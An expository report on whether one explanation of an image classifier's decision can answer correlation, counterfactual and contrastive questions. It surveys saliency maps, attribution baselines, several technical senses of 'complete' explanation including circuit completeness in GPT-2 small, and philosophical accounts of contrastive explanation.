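# Complete explanations of deep networks: can one explanation answer correlation, counterfactual and contrastive questions?

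## Image classifiers, heat maps and the three questions

Deep neural networks label photographs, medical scans and seismic images without giving a reason. Explainability research tries to supply the reason afterwards. For images, it mostly uses heat maps, which are coloured overlays marking the parts of a picture that mattered to the network. In *Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks*, AlRegib and Prabhushankar (2022) proposed calling an explanation complete if it answers three questions about any class the network has learned: why the network made its decision, what it would have decided on different evidence, and why it chose this class rather than another.

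### From pixels to a decision

An image classifier is a function that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one number for each class on a fixed list. The list often comes from ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs whose standard version has 1,000 classes, many of them breeds of dog or species of bird. The numbers, called logits, are raw scores with no fixed scale. The decision, P, is the class with the largest logit, and Q is any other class on the list.

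A final step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities. If $S_c$ is the logit of class $c$, its probability is

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

The classes rank in the same order by probability as by logit. Suppose a network with three classes gives a picture the logits 3 for bullmastiff, 2 for boxer and 0 for tiger cat. The probabilities are then about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. If the boxer logit drops from 2 to 0, the probability of bullmastiff rises to 0.91, although its own logit has not changed.

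In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) searched for the image that a network scores highest for a given class. They used the class's logit rather than its probability, because a search on the probability can succeed by lowering the other classes' scores. The choice also matters for explanations, because an explanation of a probability is partly about the rival classes, unlike an explanation of a single logit.

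### Gradients and saliency maps

A gradient measures how fast an output changes when an input changes slightly. If the gradient of the bullmastiff logit with respect to some pixel is 2, raising that pixel by 0.01 raises the logit by roughly 0.02. The backpropagation algorithm computes this gradient for every pixel in one backward pass through the network. Training uses the same algorithm to compute the gradient of the loss, a measure of error, with respect to the network's weights, and then adjusts those weights.

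Simonyan and colleagues used pixel gradients to explain a classifier's output. If a logit were a weighted sum of pixels, the size of each weight would show how much its pixel matters. A deep network is very different from a weighted sum overall, but a weighted sum approximates it near any one image, and the weights of that approximation are the gradients. Their saliency map gives each pixel the absolute value of its gradient, or the largest absolute value if the pixel has several colour channels. A saliency map drawn in colour over the photograph is a heat map. Attribution is the wider term for any method that scores each input feature for its share in an output.

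The gradient approximation holds only for small changes to the image, and removing a dog is a large change. If the logit is flat near the image, a pixel can have a gradient close to zero and still belong to a region whose removal would change the decision.

The maps in the rest of this literature are often coarser. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced *Grad-CAM*, which scores regions instead of single pixels, on a grid of 14 by 14 cells for the networks they mainly used. They criticized some earlier pixel-level methods for producing almost identical maps for "cat" and "dog" on a picture containing both animals. A Grad-CAM map changes visibly with the class the user selects, which can be any class, including one the network did not choose.

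All of these explanations are post-hoc, meaning they come after the network has finished training and made its decision, and they don't change that decision. AlRegib and Prabhushankar call their three kinds of explanation "observed" to mark this and to distinguish them from causal experiments in which a researcher manipulates the data itself.

### Baselines: what stands for absence

Many attribution methods compare the image with a version of it from which the evidence has been removed. Every pixel must still have a value, so these methods take replacement values from a reference input called the baseline.

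*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) suggests a black image as the baseline for image networks because the network's prediction there is close to zero. The method it introduces, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the actual image, then multiplies each pixel's total by the difference between the pixel and its baseline value. If a pixel is black in the actual image, that difference is zero, so its score is zero however much it affected the prediction. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of a black camera, whose pixels can receive no credit for the decision "camera".

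The average of all ImageNet images is also a flawed baseline. It is a uniform grey, which, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, can be very unlike the photographs a network has seen. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) raises a deeper problem. It argues that people see black or grey patches as hiding information, but that the patches contain information for a network because of its training history, so what counts as empty varies between models. The question "What if the dog were absent?" is therefore underspecified until someone says what replaces the dog. Black pixels, a blur and a lawn would make three different images, which the network may label differently.

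### Three questions about one photograph

The standard illustration is a photograph of a dog and a cat. In *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks*, Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues (2020) took it from the Grad-CAM work of Selvaraju and colleagues and ran it through VGG-16, a widely used image network, which classified it as "bullmastiff". Boxer, a similar breed, is a strong alternative. When Selvaraju and colleagues tested the photograph with VGG-16, they recorded a probability of 0.40 for boxer and 0.1 for tiger cat.

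The correlation question is "Why bullmastiff?", meaning which features in the image are associated with the decision. AlRegib and Prabhushankar answer it with a heat map that marks the dog's face. They chose the word "correlation" to avoid claiming that these features cause the decision.

"What if the bullmastiff were not in the image?" is a counterfactual question. Their map for it marks the cat, and they take this to mean that the network would have decided based on the cat if the dog's features were missing. They also mention "What if the dog had feathers?" and "What if the dog had a longer neck?", which change the dog rather than remove it. The answer to each of these questions is an output, what the network would decide. A heat map shows a region, and the viewer has to infer the output from it.

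The contrastive question is "Why bullmastiff, rather than boxer?" The map for this question highlights the bullmastiff's heavy jowls and also the cat. The jowls make sense as an answer because the two breeds differ around the snout. The cat is harder to explain, because its presence is no more evidence against a boxer than against a bullmastiff. The map that Prabhushankar and colleagues produced by setting Q equal to P also highlights the cat. They interpret that map as showing what keeps the network from full confidence in its decision.

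With 1,000 classes, every image allows 999 contrastive questions of the form "Why P, rather than Q?". Prabhushankar and colleagues computed all 999 maps for this photograph and found that most were alike. When Q is a golf ball or a minibus, the map highlights the dog's face, as it does for the plain question "Why bullmastiff?". The choice of Q visibly changes the map mainly when Q resembles P.

Their second example makes that point with birds. Spoonbills and flamingos both have pink bodies of similar shape, but only the flamingo has a long, S-shaped neck. In the teaching version, from the lecture *Visual Explainability in Machine Learning* (Prabhushankar and AlRegib, 2023), a child who has never heard of spoonbills asks "Why spoonbill?", and the heat map highlights the pink, round body and the straight beak. An ornithologist asks "Why spoonbill, rather than flamingo?", and the map highlights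 the neck, because the pink body doesn't distinguish the two birds. A fox asks "Why spoonbill, rather than fox?", and the map highlights nearly the whole bird. The legs of spoonbills and flamingos also differ, but the ornithologist's map leaves them unmarked, and Prabhushankar and AlRegib conclude that the network has not learned that difference.

These toy examples illustrate the questions and are not evidence about how networks behave. They do show how much the viewer contributes. A highlighted neck shows the ornithologist where to look, but the ornithologist must already know that the relevant fact is the lack of an S-shape.

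Some writers would not treat the three questions as equals. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of work on explanation in philosophy and the social sciences, argues that why-questions are contrastive, so "Why P?" means "Why P rather than Q?" with Q left unstated. The survey classes what-if questions as "how" questions, separate from why-questions.

### Two meanings of "contrastive"

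Logic-based research on explanation uses the word "contrastive" in a different sense. In the usage above, which *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) works out formally, a contrastive question has a fact, P, and a foil, the alternative Q that did not happen. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) starts from the same idea, but defines a contrastive explanation as a minimal set of input features that can be changed, with all the others held fixed, to yield a decision other than P. This definition contains no Q, and the paper acknowledges that it answers "why not not-P?".

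In their running example, a small decision tree predicts whether a user will read or skip an item, and it predicts "reads" for one short item. Changing the length from short to long changes the prediction to "skips", so the length alone is a contrastive explanation. The example doesn't show the difference between "something other than reads" and "skips", because with only two classes they are the same outcome.

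With three classes, contrastive explanations can differ depending on whether the definition includes a specific alternative class, Q. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (Darwiche and Ji, 2022) gives an example in which an input has two features, X and Y, each with two possible values, and the classifier puts it in class 2. Flipping X moves the input to class 1, and flipping Y moves it to class 3. Under the definition without a Q, X and Y are each a contrastive explanation, but only Y answers "Why class 2 rather than class 3?" Darwiche and Ji call an explanation directed at a named class "targeted" and rename the untargeted ones "necessary reasons".

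The meaning of "counterfactual" is no more settled. In much other work, any minimal change that alters a decision would count as a counterfactual explanation. Under one definition that Darwiche and Ji discuss, the term applies only to the nearest altered input that is assigned to a different class, which is a whole input rather than a set of features. They note that the definitions in use are not always compatible.

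Conflicting uses of "contrastive" also appear outside logic. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) study image classifiers and define a contrastive explanation as a minimal set of concepts, such as "harbour" or "forest", whose erasure from the network's internal representation changes the prediction. This definition doesn't specify an alternative prediction, Q. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) also leaves Q out. By contrast, *Counterfactual based Saliency Map Towards Visual Contrastive Explanations for Neural Networks* (2023) uses "Why P, rather than Q?" as its contrastive question. The rest of this report uses the terms as the table defines them.

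| Term | Meaning from here on | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive question | "Why P rather than Q?", with Q named | Targeted contrastive explanation (for the answer) |
| Counterfactual question | "What would the network output if stated features were absent or different?" | What-if question |
| Necessary reason | A minimal set of the input's features that, suitably changed, changes the decision; no Q named | Contrastive explanation, in logic-based work |
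| Sufficient reason | A minimal set of the input's features that fixes the decision whatever the other features are | Abductive explanation |

### Two toy classifiers

Exact arguments about photographs are difficult because nobody can list every input and check what the network does with it. We can instead use two classifiers small enough to write out in full. Each takes two cues, A and B, which are either present or absent, and outputs "yes" or "no". The AND classifier outputs "yes" only if both cues are present, and the OR classifier outputs "yes" if at least one is.

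| Cue A | Cue B | AND classifier | OR classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | yes | yes |
| present | absent | no | yes |
| absent | present | no | yes |
| absent | absent | no | no |

The central question is whether one explanation of a network's decision, in particular one saliency map, can answer the correlation, counterfactual and contrastive questions.

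## What it can mean to call an explanation complete

Researchers had given the word "complete" several technical meanings before AlRegib and Prabhushankar defined theirs, and have added more since. These meanings apply to different things, including sets of answers, lists of scores and parts of a network, so a method's explanations can be complete in one sense and badly incomplete in another.

### Every question, or the whole system

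Question-completeness concerns the range of questions an explanation can answer. AlRegib and Prabhushankar define a complete explanation as a union of functions that maximise the probability of the features given the class, for every class the network can output. They use a sum of probabilities to derive that such an explanation answers correlation, counterfactual and contrastive questions. "Why bluejay?" is a legitimate question about the photograph of the dog and the cat, because the network has learned that class, but they call it irrelevant because the photograph contains no bluejay. They suggest "Why bullmastiff, rather than a bluejay?" as a better way to ask about the same class. A single Grad-CAM map for "bullmastiff" is incomplete by this definition, because it doesn't address two of the three kinds of question or the other 999 classes.

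An older idea of completeness requires explaining every parameter. Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) hold a view of this kind in *Explaining Explanations*. They call an explanation complete if it accurately describes how a system operates, and more complete if it lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. LIME, a method they discuss, fits a simple weighted sum to a network's behaviour around one input. It helps a person predict the effect of small edits to that input but guarantees nothing about other inputs, so it ranks low. DeepRED rewrites a whole network as a decision tree. Its trees follow the network closely and rank much higher, but they can be very large. A list of every mathematical operation and parameter in the network ranks highest, and Gilpin and colleagues call it perfectly complete.

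They contrast completeness with interpretability, which requires a description simple enough for a person to understand, in a vocabulary meaningful to that person. They think it is difficult to achieve both at once. But their introduction also calls a system "complete" if it can answer relevant questions and be audited, which is closer to question-completeness than to a list of parameters.

*Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2019) uses the word in yet another sense, to mean that no further explanations of a prediction remain to be found. When the OR classifier's input contains both cues, "cue A is present" and "cue B is present" each explain the "yes", so an explanation that mentions only A is incomplete in this sense.

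### Accounting for a single output

Summation completeness applies to attributions. If $F(x)$ is the network's output for the input $x$, $F(x')$ its output for the baseline $x'$, and $a_i$ the score of feature $i$, then

$$\sum_i a_i = F(x) - F(x')$$

Integrated gradients satisfy the completeness axiom because, by the fundamental theorem of calculus, adding up a function's slope along a path gives its total change along that path. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* describes the axiom as a sanity check that the accounting is "somewhat comprehensive". The check matters more when people use the score itself, as when a model sets an insurance premium, than when they only want the top label. The paper adds that completeness is also a desired property of two other methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass the prediction score back through the network's layers to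 the input.

Plain gradients violate the axiom. Let $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, with baseline 0 and input 2. The output rises from 0 to 1, so the axiom requires the only feature to have a score of 1. But the function is flat at 2, so the gradient gives that feature a score of 0.

But attributions that satisfy the axiom can still disagree with each other. Economists who study how to share a project's cost among its users have long had the same requirement, and *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) notes that it is called efficiency. One of their solutions, the Shapley value, switches the features from baseline to actual value one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each feature adds. Suppose the function is the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients give the first feature 1 and the second 0, because the first is always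 the smaller along the straight path from baseline to input. Shapley values give each feature one half. Both attributions add up to 1, as the axiom requires, and *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* says the choice between the methods is somewhat subjective.

Attribution scores can add up to the change in output and still be absurd, for example if the top-left pixel of every image receives the entire change and all the other pixels receive zero. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) says that scores that add up in this way give "a complete account of function change", but it also lists a separate axiom, called dummy, that gives a score of zero to any input with no effect on the function.

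Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, loosened the requirement. They call a saliency map $S(x)$ complete if one fixed rule $\phi$ recovers the output from the map and the input together:

$$\phi(S(x), x) = f(x) \quad \text{for all } f \text{ and } x$$

The rule must use the map. A second version of the definition adds a baseline with its own map, and recovers the difference between the two outputs.

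Plain gradients fail here too. The functions $2x + 1$ and $2x + 5$ have the same gradient everywhere, so the output can't be recovered from the gradient and the input alone. Srinivas and Fleuret fix this by also scoring the network's biases, the constants added inside each layer. For $2x + 1$ at $x = 3$, the input part is 6 and the bias part is 1, which add up to the output of 7. Their full-gradient representation does this for networks built from the common ReLU unit, but it needs a score for every bias as well as every pixel, so it is no longer a saliency map. They also prove that, in general, no saliency map can be complete in this way and have scores that stay constant wherever the function is linear.

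Their definition also allows an absurd case, where a map that stores the output in its first pixel and zeros everywhere else is complete because the rule only has to read that pixel.

### Concepts that are enough to predict the label

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, explain a network through concepts, such as grass or a round head with large eyes. A concept here is a direction in the activations of one of the network's hidden layers, and an image has a high score for it if some part of the image produces activations close to that direction. To test a set of concepts, they throw away everything in the layer except the concept scores, train a small network to rebuild the layer's activations from them, and feed the result through the remaining layers. The completeness score is

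$$\eta = \frac{a_{\text{concepts}} - a_{\text{random}}}{a_{\text{network}} - a_{\text{random}}}$$

where the three terms are the accuracies of the rebuilt version, of random guessing and of the original network. A score of 1 means that the concepts support the network's full accuracy, and 0 means that they are no better than guessing.

Yeh and colleagues give the example of a network that outputs 1 when an odd number of its concepts are present. If each concept is present half the time, independently of the others, then someone who knows all the concepts but one can only guess the output. That incomplete set scores 0, and adding the last concept raises the score to 1. On film reviews, four concepts scored 0.97 for a network with an accuracy of 0.9. Yeh and colleagues then appended fragments typical of each concept to the test reviews. The average prediction, originally 0.516, fell to 0.103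 with fragments of a strongly negative concept and rose to 0.678 with those of a strongly positive one. This experiment gives better evidence than the score alone that the network uses these concepts, because it changes the input.

They warn that a set of concepts can score highly and still make no sense to people, so their search also rewards concepts whose closest image patches look alike. Researchers in this area still use the word "completeness", as in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026).

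### Circuits in language models

A circuit is the part of a network that carries out some task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found a circuit in GPT-2 small, an early language model, for completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right next word is "Mary". The circuit consists of 26 attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. To run it alone, they replaced the output of every other head with its average over similar sentences with unrelated names. They measured performance as the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, averaged over many sentences. The whole model scored 3.56 and the circuit scored 3.10, or 87% of the model's performance.

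"Interpretability in the Wild" calls a circuit faithful if it performs the task as well as the whole model, and argues that faithfulness isn't enough. Suppose a model runs two identical circuits in parallel and combines them with an OR. Either circuit alone reproduces the behaviour, but an explanation that describes only one misses half of what the model uses. GPT-2 small has such redundancy. Knocking out all the heads that normally copy the correct name into the output reduced performance by only 5%, because backup heads took over.

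Their completeness criterion therefore compares the circuit $C$ with the model $M$ under damage. With $F$ for average performance, the difference

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

must be small for every set $K$ of components inside the circuit, where $C \setminus K$ is the circuit with $K$ knocked out. Nobody can check every $K$, since 26 heads already have about 67 million subsets. The circuit did well when Wang and colleagues chose $K$ at random or knocked out a whole class of heads. When they searched for the most damaging sets, they found differences of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's whole score. By its own discoverers' definition, the best-known circuit of its time was incomplete.

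Later work mostly replaced the criterion with a simpler one. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) recount in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* that researchers worried that testing a small sample of sets gave unreliable results, and proposed removing the circuit from the model and checking that performance collapses. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) scores this removal test on a scale where 0 is best, meaning that the model does no better without its circuit than with everything knocked out. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) treats completeness and necessity as the same criterion.

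The removal test is weaker than the original criterion. The original criterion becomes a test of faithfulness when we knock out nothing, and the removal test when we knock out the whole circuit, so a circuit that meets it passes both tests. But a circuit can pass both tests without meeting the original criterion. For example, a model might get the name right whenever its reader works together with either its copier or a backup copier. The circuit "reader and copier" reproduces the behaviour, and removing it destroys the behaviour, so it scores perfectly on faithfulness and removal. If we knock out only the copier, however, the circuit fails while the model still works using the backup, so the original criterion detects that the circuit is missing a component.

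The AND and OR classifiers show why the simpler tests can also select different circuits. Suppose each cue reaches the output by its own path. In the OR classifier, keeping one path preserves a "yes", but both must be cut to stop it. In the AND classifier, a "yes" needs both paths, so cutting either one stops it. Chen and colleagues prove a general version for gates that feed the output directly. The smallest faithful circuit contains every input to each AND gate and one input to each OR gate, while the smallest circuit that passes the removal test contains one input to each AND gate and every input to each OR gate.

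Experiments have exposed further weaknesses of removal. In *Query Circuits* (2025), removing the circuit made the model perform badly whichever method had found it, even though the circuits differed in how well they reproduced the behaviour. In *Slaying the Hydra* (2026), Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues measured the effect of removing each group of heads by itself on the name task in GPT-2 small. The backup heads scored as more important than the primary ones, 0.74 against 0.14, because they compensate when the primary heads are removed. When the measurement also averaged over cases in which other heads could not compensate, the primary heads scored higher, 1.16 against 0.60. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also point out that removing a circuit may do damage because many other tasks use the same components.

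Researchers have not settled on one meaning of "complete". *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) applies the three criteria of Wang and colleagues to how models pick up labels from examples in a prompt. It calls a set of 189 heads complete, within the layers it studied, after a test in which those heads alone did better than the intact model. Under Wang and colleagues' 2022 definitions, this test measures faithfulness, and doing better than the model counts as a mismatch. The paper also considers completeness in another sense, which is whether the chosen heads still do their job on prompts that were not used to choose them.

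### The ideal explanatory text

The philosopher Peter Railton's *Probability, Explanation, and Information* (1981) is about scientific explanation in general. It describes an ideal explanatory text for an event, which would include every cause that led up to it, the mechanisms that connect those causes, and the laws that govern them. Scientists never write such a text out in full. On Railton's account, an ordinary explanation works by supplying some of the information the ideal text would contain.

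The ideal text explaining the label "bullmastiff" would include the weights, every step of the calculation, the training photographs, the training procedure that produced the weights, and the events that put a cat beside the dog, so a file of weights is only part of it.

### Which meanings imply which

These definitions apply to different kinds of object, so we compare them using a common test. One meaning implies another if someone who has an explanation that is complete in the first sense, along with the relevant images or test data, could work out one that is complete in the second sense without further access to the network. The table shows which of the seven main meanings imply which others, using the original criterion for circuits.

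| Meaning | What must hold | Meanings it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal explanatory text | The text contains every cause, mechanism and law behind the decision | All the others |
| Whole system | The description contains every operation and parameter | All except the ideal text |
| Question-completeness | The explanation answers all three questions for every class | Summation and recovery, if it states an output for every edit |
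| Summation | The scores add up to the output minus the baseline output | Recovery |
| Recovery | The map and the input determine the output | Summation |
| Concepts | The concept scores support the network's full accuracy | None |
| Circuit | Circuit and model perform alike under every knockout inside the circuit | None |

The entry for question-completeness depends on how we read the counterfactual question. Any image is an edited version of any other, so if the explanation must state the network's output for every possible edit, it contains the network's entire input-output behaviour. We can then calculate differences from a baseline. Three heat maps contain far less, and a coloured region doesn't give the value of a logit.

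Even a network's full input-output behaviour doesn't determine its internal structure. A network with one path and a network with two identical parallel paths can give the same output for every input. They have different circuits and parameters, and the directions in their hidden layers can differ. So question-completeness does not imply completeness in the whole-system, circuit or concept sense.

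Summation and recovery imply each other under this test, although the same map need not satisfy both. If we double every integrated-gradients score, the scores no longer add up to the change in output, but halving their sum still recovers it. Neither property is enough for question-completeness. When both cues are present in the input and absent from the baseline, Shapley values give each cue one half in both the AND and OR classifiers, yet removing one cue changes only the AND classifier's decision. We also can't tell from the scores for one input which concepts or components the network needs on other inputs.

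A complete set of concepts can omit a cue. If cues A and B always appear together in the test data, cue A alone predicts the output of both toy classifiers perfectly and earns a completeness score of 1. But we cannot learn from A what would happen if B were absent, which differs between the classifiers, or what path B takes through the network. A score of 1 also does not guarantee that we can recover individual outputs, because the score measures accuracy against the true labels. If the network misjudges ten reviews out of a hundred and predictions from the concepts are wrong on ten others, the score is 1 although the two sets of predictions differ on twenty reviews.

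Circuits have a similar gap, because the criterion compares averages. A circuit can match the model's average by doing better than the model on some sentences and failing on others. It then reproduces neither the model's output for a particular sentence nor the model's accuracy. The criterion also covers only the chosen task. GPT-2 small gave the right name an average probability of 49%, so about half the probability went to other continuations. Comparing "Mary" with "John" doesn't explain why the model gave "Mary" a higher probability than any of those.

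### The network as its own explanation

The table puts the whole-system description near the top, which creates a problem for question-completeness. Suppose someone who asks for an explanation of the label "bullmastiff" receives the network's weights and instructions for running it. They can answer every what-if question by editing the photograph and running the network on the result. For "Why bullmastiff, rather than boxer?" they can try edits until the two logits swap order. For "Why bullmastiff?" they can search for the regions that keep the label in place. The three questions don't rule out this explanation, and it is more accurate than any heat map could be.

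It also leaves the person no better off, since they could already run the network without an explanation. Gilpin and colleagues report that ResNet, a popular image network, has about 50 million parameters and performs about 10 billion operations per image. Doing those operations by hand, at one per second, would take more than 300 years for a single photograph.

The problem is how much the reader has to absorb, not that the description is exhaustive. The four-row table for the AND classifier is also a full description of its system, but anyone can take it in at a glance.

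One remedy is to require that an explanation be minimal. The criteria of Wang and colleagues need this requirement because, if we take the whole model as the circuit, its faithfulness is perfect and every difference under knockouts is zero. Their third criterion therefore requires each component to make a difference once some set of other components has been removed. This excludes idle parts, but a network can be enormous and have none. A limit on size is more direct, and Chen and colleagues measure the share of the model's connections that a circuit retains. But size is a poor guide unless we know the audience. A short list of hidden-layer directions may be useful to an engineer and meaningless to a doctor, so the criterion has to name an audience, or at least a vocabulary that the audience already has.

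A good reply to all this is that completeness and comprehensibility are separate virtues. Gilpin and colleagues treat them that way and want researchers to judge a method by the whole range of trade-offs it offers between the two. On this view, the weights can without paradox be a complete explanation that is nearly useless to people. Railton's ideal text fits this view as well, since nobody expects to read it. Keeping the two apart also prevents a misleading account from making up for its omissions by being easy to read. This matters because people tend to prefer simple explanations, and Gilpin and colleagues consider it unethical to win their trust with a simplified description whose limits they cannot understand.

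The reply is right about what the words mean, but it weakens question-completeness as a goal. AlRegib and Prabhushankar recommend that researchers create complete explanations, and they dismiss inspecting every parameter as impractical in a model such as GPT-3, which has 175 billion. But their three questions alone don't rule out such an inspection, so every trained network meets the standard before anyone has explained it. To be useful, the standard must also measure how much a specified reader has to take in to get the answers.

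## Whether answering one question also answers the others

A complete explanation could be short if the answer to one question also answered the other two. Philosophers have argued since the 1980s about whether "Why P rather than Q?" differs from "Why P?". Causation researchers have studied when correlations are enough to determine what would happen after a change.

### Contrast classes

In 1980 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen discussed the question "Why did Adam eat the apple?" It could be about why Adam ate the apple rather than throwing it away, why he ate it rather than another fruit, or why he, rather than Satan, ate it. Gijsbers (2018), in *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation*, points out that "because he was hungry" may explain why Adam didn't throw the apple away, but not why he preferred it to the other fruit. Van Fraassen concluded that a why-question needs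 a contrast class, a set containing the fact to be explained, P, and its alternatives. *Contrastive Explanation* describes his account as saying that the questioner assumes P is true and every other member of the set is false, and that a good answer cites something true and relevant to P.

A few examples can't prove that every why-question works this way. Paul Humphreys objected that someone may wonder why a sample of copper burned green without wondering why it didn't burn red. A defender of van Fraassen can reply that the alternative is "not burning green", but that contrast excludes nothing. David-Hillel Ruben called such phrasing "a tedious pleonasm".

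Most of this dispute doesn't arise for image classifiers, because their designers have already fixed a contrast class. "Why bullmastiff?" means "Why bullmastiff rather than any of the other 999 classes?" unless the questioner has a narrower contrast in mind.

### "Why P rather than Q?" and "Why P and not Q?"

Temple argued in 1988 that contrastive questions are equivalent to ordinary why-questions. Someone who asks "Why P rather than Q?" assumes that P happened and Q did not, so the fact to explain is "P and not Q". We explain that fact by explaining P and explaining not-Q. If P and Q can't both happen, not-Q needs no separate explanation, because P rules out Q. On this view, an answer to "Why P?" would answer every contrastive question about P.

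In *Making a Difference*, Lipton objects that ruling out Q is not enough. Suppose Johnson and Williams took steroids, Christie didn't, and Johnson won a race against both. Johnson's steroids explain why Johnson rather than Christie won, but not why Johnson rather than Williams won. Yet Johnson's victory rules out a win by either rival, so on Temple's view the steroids should explain both contrasts or neither.

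In many contrasts, P and Q could also both have happened. The standard example involves paresis, a disease that only a minority of people with untreated syphilis develop. Kitcher attributes the original case to Scriven, and in Lipton's version, Smith gets paresis and Jones does not. Smith's illness did nothing to protect Jones, so explaining why Smith fell ill doesn't explain why Jones stayed well. But if only Smith had syphilis, that difference explains why he rather than Jones got paresis, even though most people with syphilis never do.

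Temple's account also requires any answer to "Why P rather than Q?" to explain P. Lipton offers a counterexample in which he saw the play *Jumpers* on a night when *Candide* was also running. His taste for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but not why he went out at all. Carroll replies that the preference does explain why Lipton saw *Jumpers*. Gijsbers answers with a man who keeps sticking a knife into his hand and says that putting the hand in a fire would hurt more. This may explain why he chose the knife over the fire, but Carroll's reply would commit us to saying that it also explains why he is stabbing himself, which it hardly does.

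In 1990, Lipton proposed the Difference Condition, which says that to explain why P rather than Q, we must cite a cause of P together with the absence of a corresponding event in the history of not-Q. Smith's syphilis meets this condition because Jones did not have syphilis. David Lewis had suggested a different test, which requires a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q if Q had happened. Lewis went to Monash University rather than Oxford because Monash invited him, and an invitation from Monash would not have caused a trip to Oxford. But if Oxford had also invited him, the Monash invitation would still pass Lewis's test, even though it would no longer explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford.

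Lipton admits he has no general rule for which events "correspond", or for how to handle several differences at once. His condition also works best when there are two actual cases to compare. The mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell because the temperature rose, but there is no second thermometer in which it fell. The same difficulty arises with an image classifier that processes one photograph of a bullmastiff, because there is no matching photograph of a boxer.

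Lipton thinks that when we compare Smith with Jones, we usually want to know how Smith's history would have differed if he had not developed paresis, and that we often use Jones because his history is the closest to that one we can observe. If so, a contrastive question is partly a counterfactual one. For a classifier, we can ask how this photograph would have to differ for the network to label it "boxer".

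### Contrastive causes in a structural model

Tim Miller's *Contrastive Explanation* formalizes the Difference Condition using a structural causal model. In this kind of model, an equation computes each variable's value from other variables, except for a few exogenous variables, which get their values from outside the model. To intervene on a variable, we replace its equation with a fixed value and recompute the variables that depend on it.

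Miller builds on a definition of actual cause by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. The current version counts a fact as an actual cause of an event if both occurred and changing the fact would have prevented the event, possibly while holding some other variables at their actual values. No smaller part of the fact can meet these conditions. When both cues are present, each cue alone is an actual cause of the AND classifier's "yes". Removing one cue would not change the OR classifier's "yes", so only the two cues together are an actual cause of it.

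A contrastive cause is a pair, consisting of the actual values $x$ of some variables $X$ and the different values $x'$ they might have had. McAreavey and Liu (2023), in *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations*, state the conditions as follows:

- $X = x$ is part of a cause of P in the actual situation.
- Q did not happen.
- After some intervention, $X = x'$ would be part of a cause of Q.
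- Every variable in $X$ has a different value in $x'$ than in $x$.
- No larger pair meets these conditions.

A toy classifier takes two inputs, body colour and neck shape. It outputs "fox" for any animal that isn't pink, "flamingo" for a pink animal with an S-shaped neck, and "spoonbill" for a pink animal with any other neck. A spoonbill's colour and neck are both actual causes of its label, because changing either would change the label, so both answer the question "Why spoonbill?" But only the neck answers "Why spoonbill rather than flamingo?", because a different colour could never help to produce "flamingo". Similarly, only the colour answers "Why spoonbill rather than fox?"

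For a cause $X = x$ to count as an explanation, Miller also requires that the questioner not already know that $X = x$. McAreavey and Liu show that this part of his definition inherits faults from Halpern and Pearl's original definition of explanation. Suppose that lightning and a dropped match are each enough to start a forest fire, and the questioner thinks that either, both or neither may have occurred. The original definition then gives no explanation of the fire, because it requires the questioner to be certain of the fire in advance. McAreavey and Liu propose two replacements for Miller's definition, based on later definitions by Halpern and by Borner that allow lightning as an explanation in some such cases.

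The condition about the questioner fits image classifiers badly for another reason. In the definition that McAreavey and Liu restate, the questioner knows the causal model but is unsure of the facts. Someone asking about a photograph can see the spoonbill's neck but doesn't know how the network uses it. The definition would reject "its neck is not S-shaped" as an explanation because the questioner already knows it. For a classifier, the useful information is usually about the causal model's equations.

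*Why this and not that?* (Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2025) uses logic to separate the difference between two classes from the background they share. For one input and the question "Why P and not Q?", the method looks for three formulas with the smallest total size. In the bird example, these are "the neck is not S-shaped", "the neck is S-shaped" and "the body is pink". The first and third together guarantee "spoonbill", and the second and third guarantee "flamingo". The pink body is the shared background, and it is included because it separates both birds from the fox. The method handles any number of classes by giving each class a formula that is true of exactly the inputs in that class.

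### A decision is 999 contrasts

For a network with logits $S_1, \dots, S_{1000}$, and leaving ties aside, the decision is P exactly when

$$S_P(x) > S_Q(x) \quad \text{for every other class } Q$$

This is a conjunction of 999 inequalities, one for each contrastive question. If we know why each inequality holds, we know why the network chose P, because choosing the largest logit involves nothing else. Temple was right, at least here, that we can explain a conjunction through its parts, but each part of this conjunction is itself a contrast.

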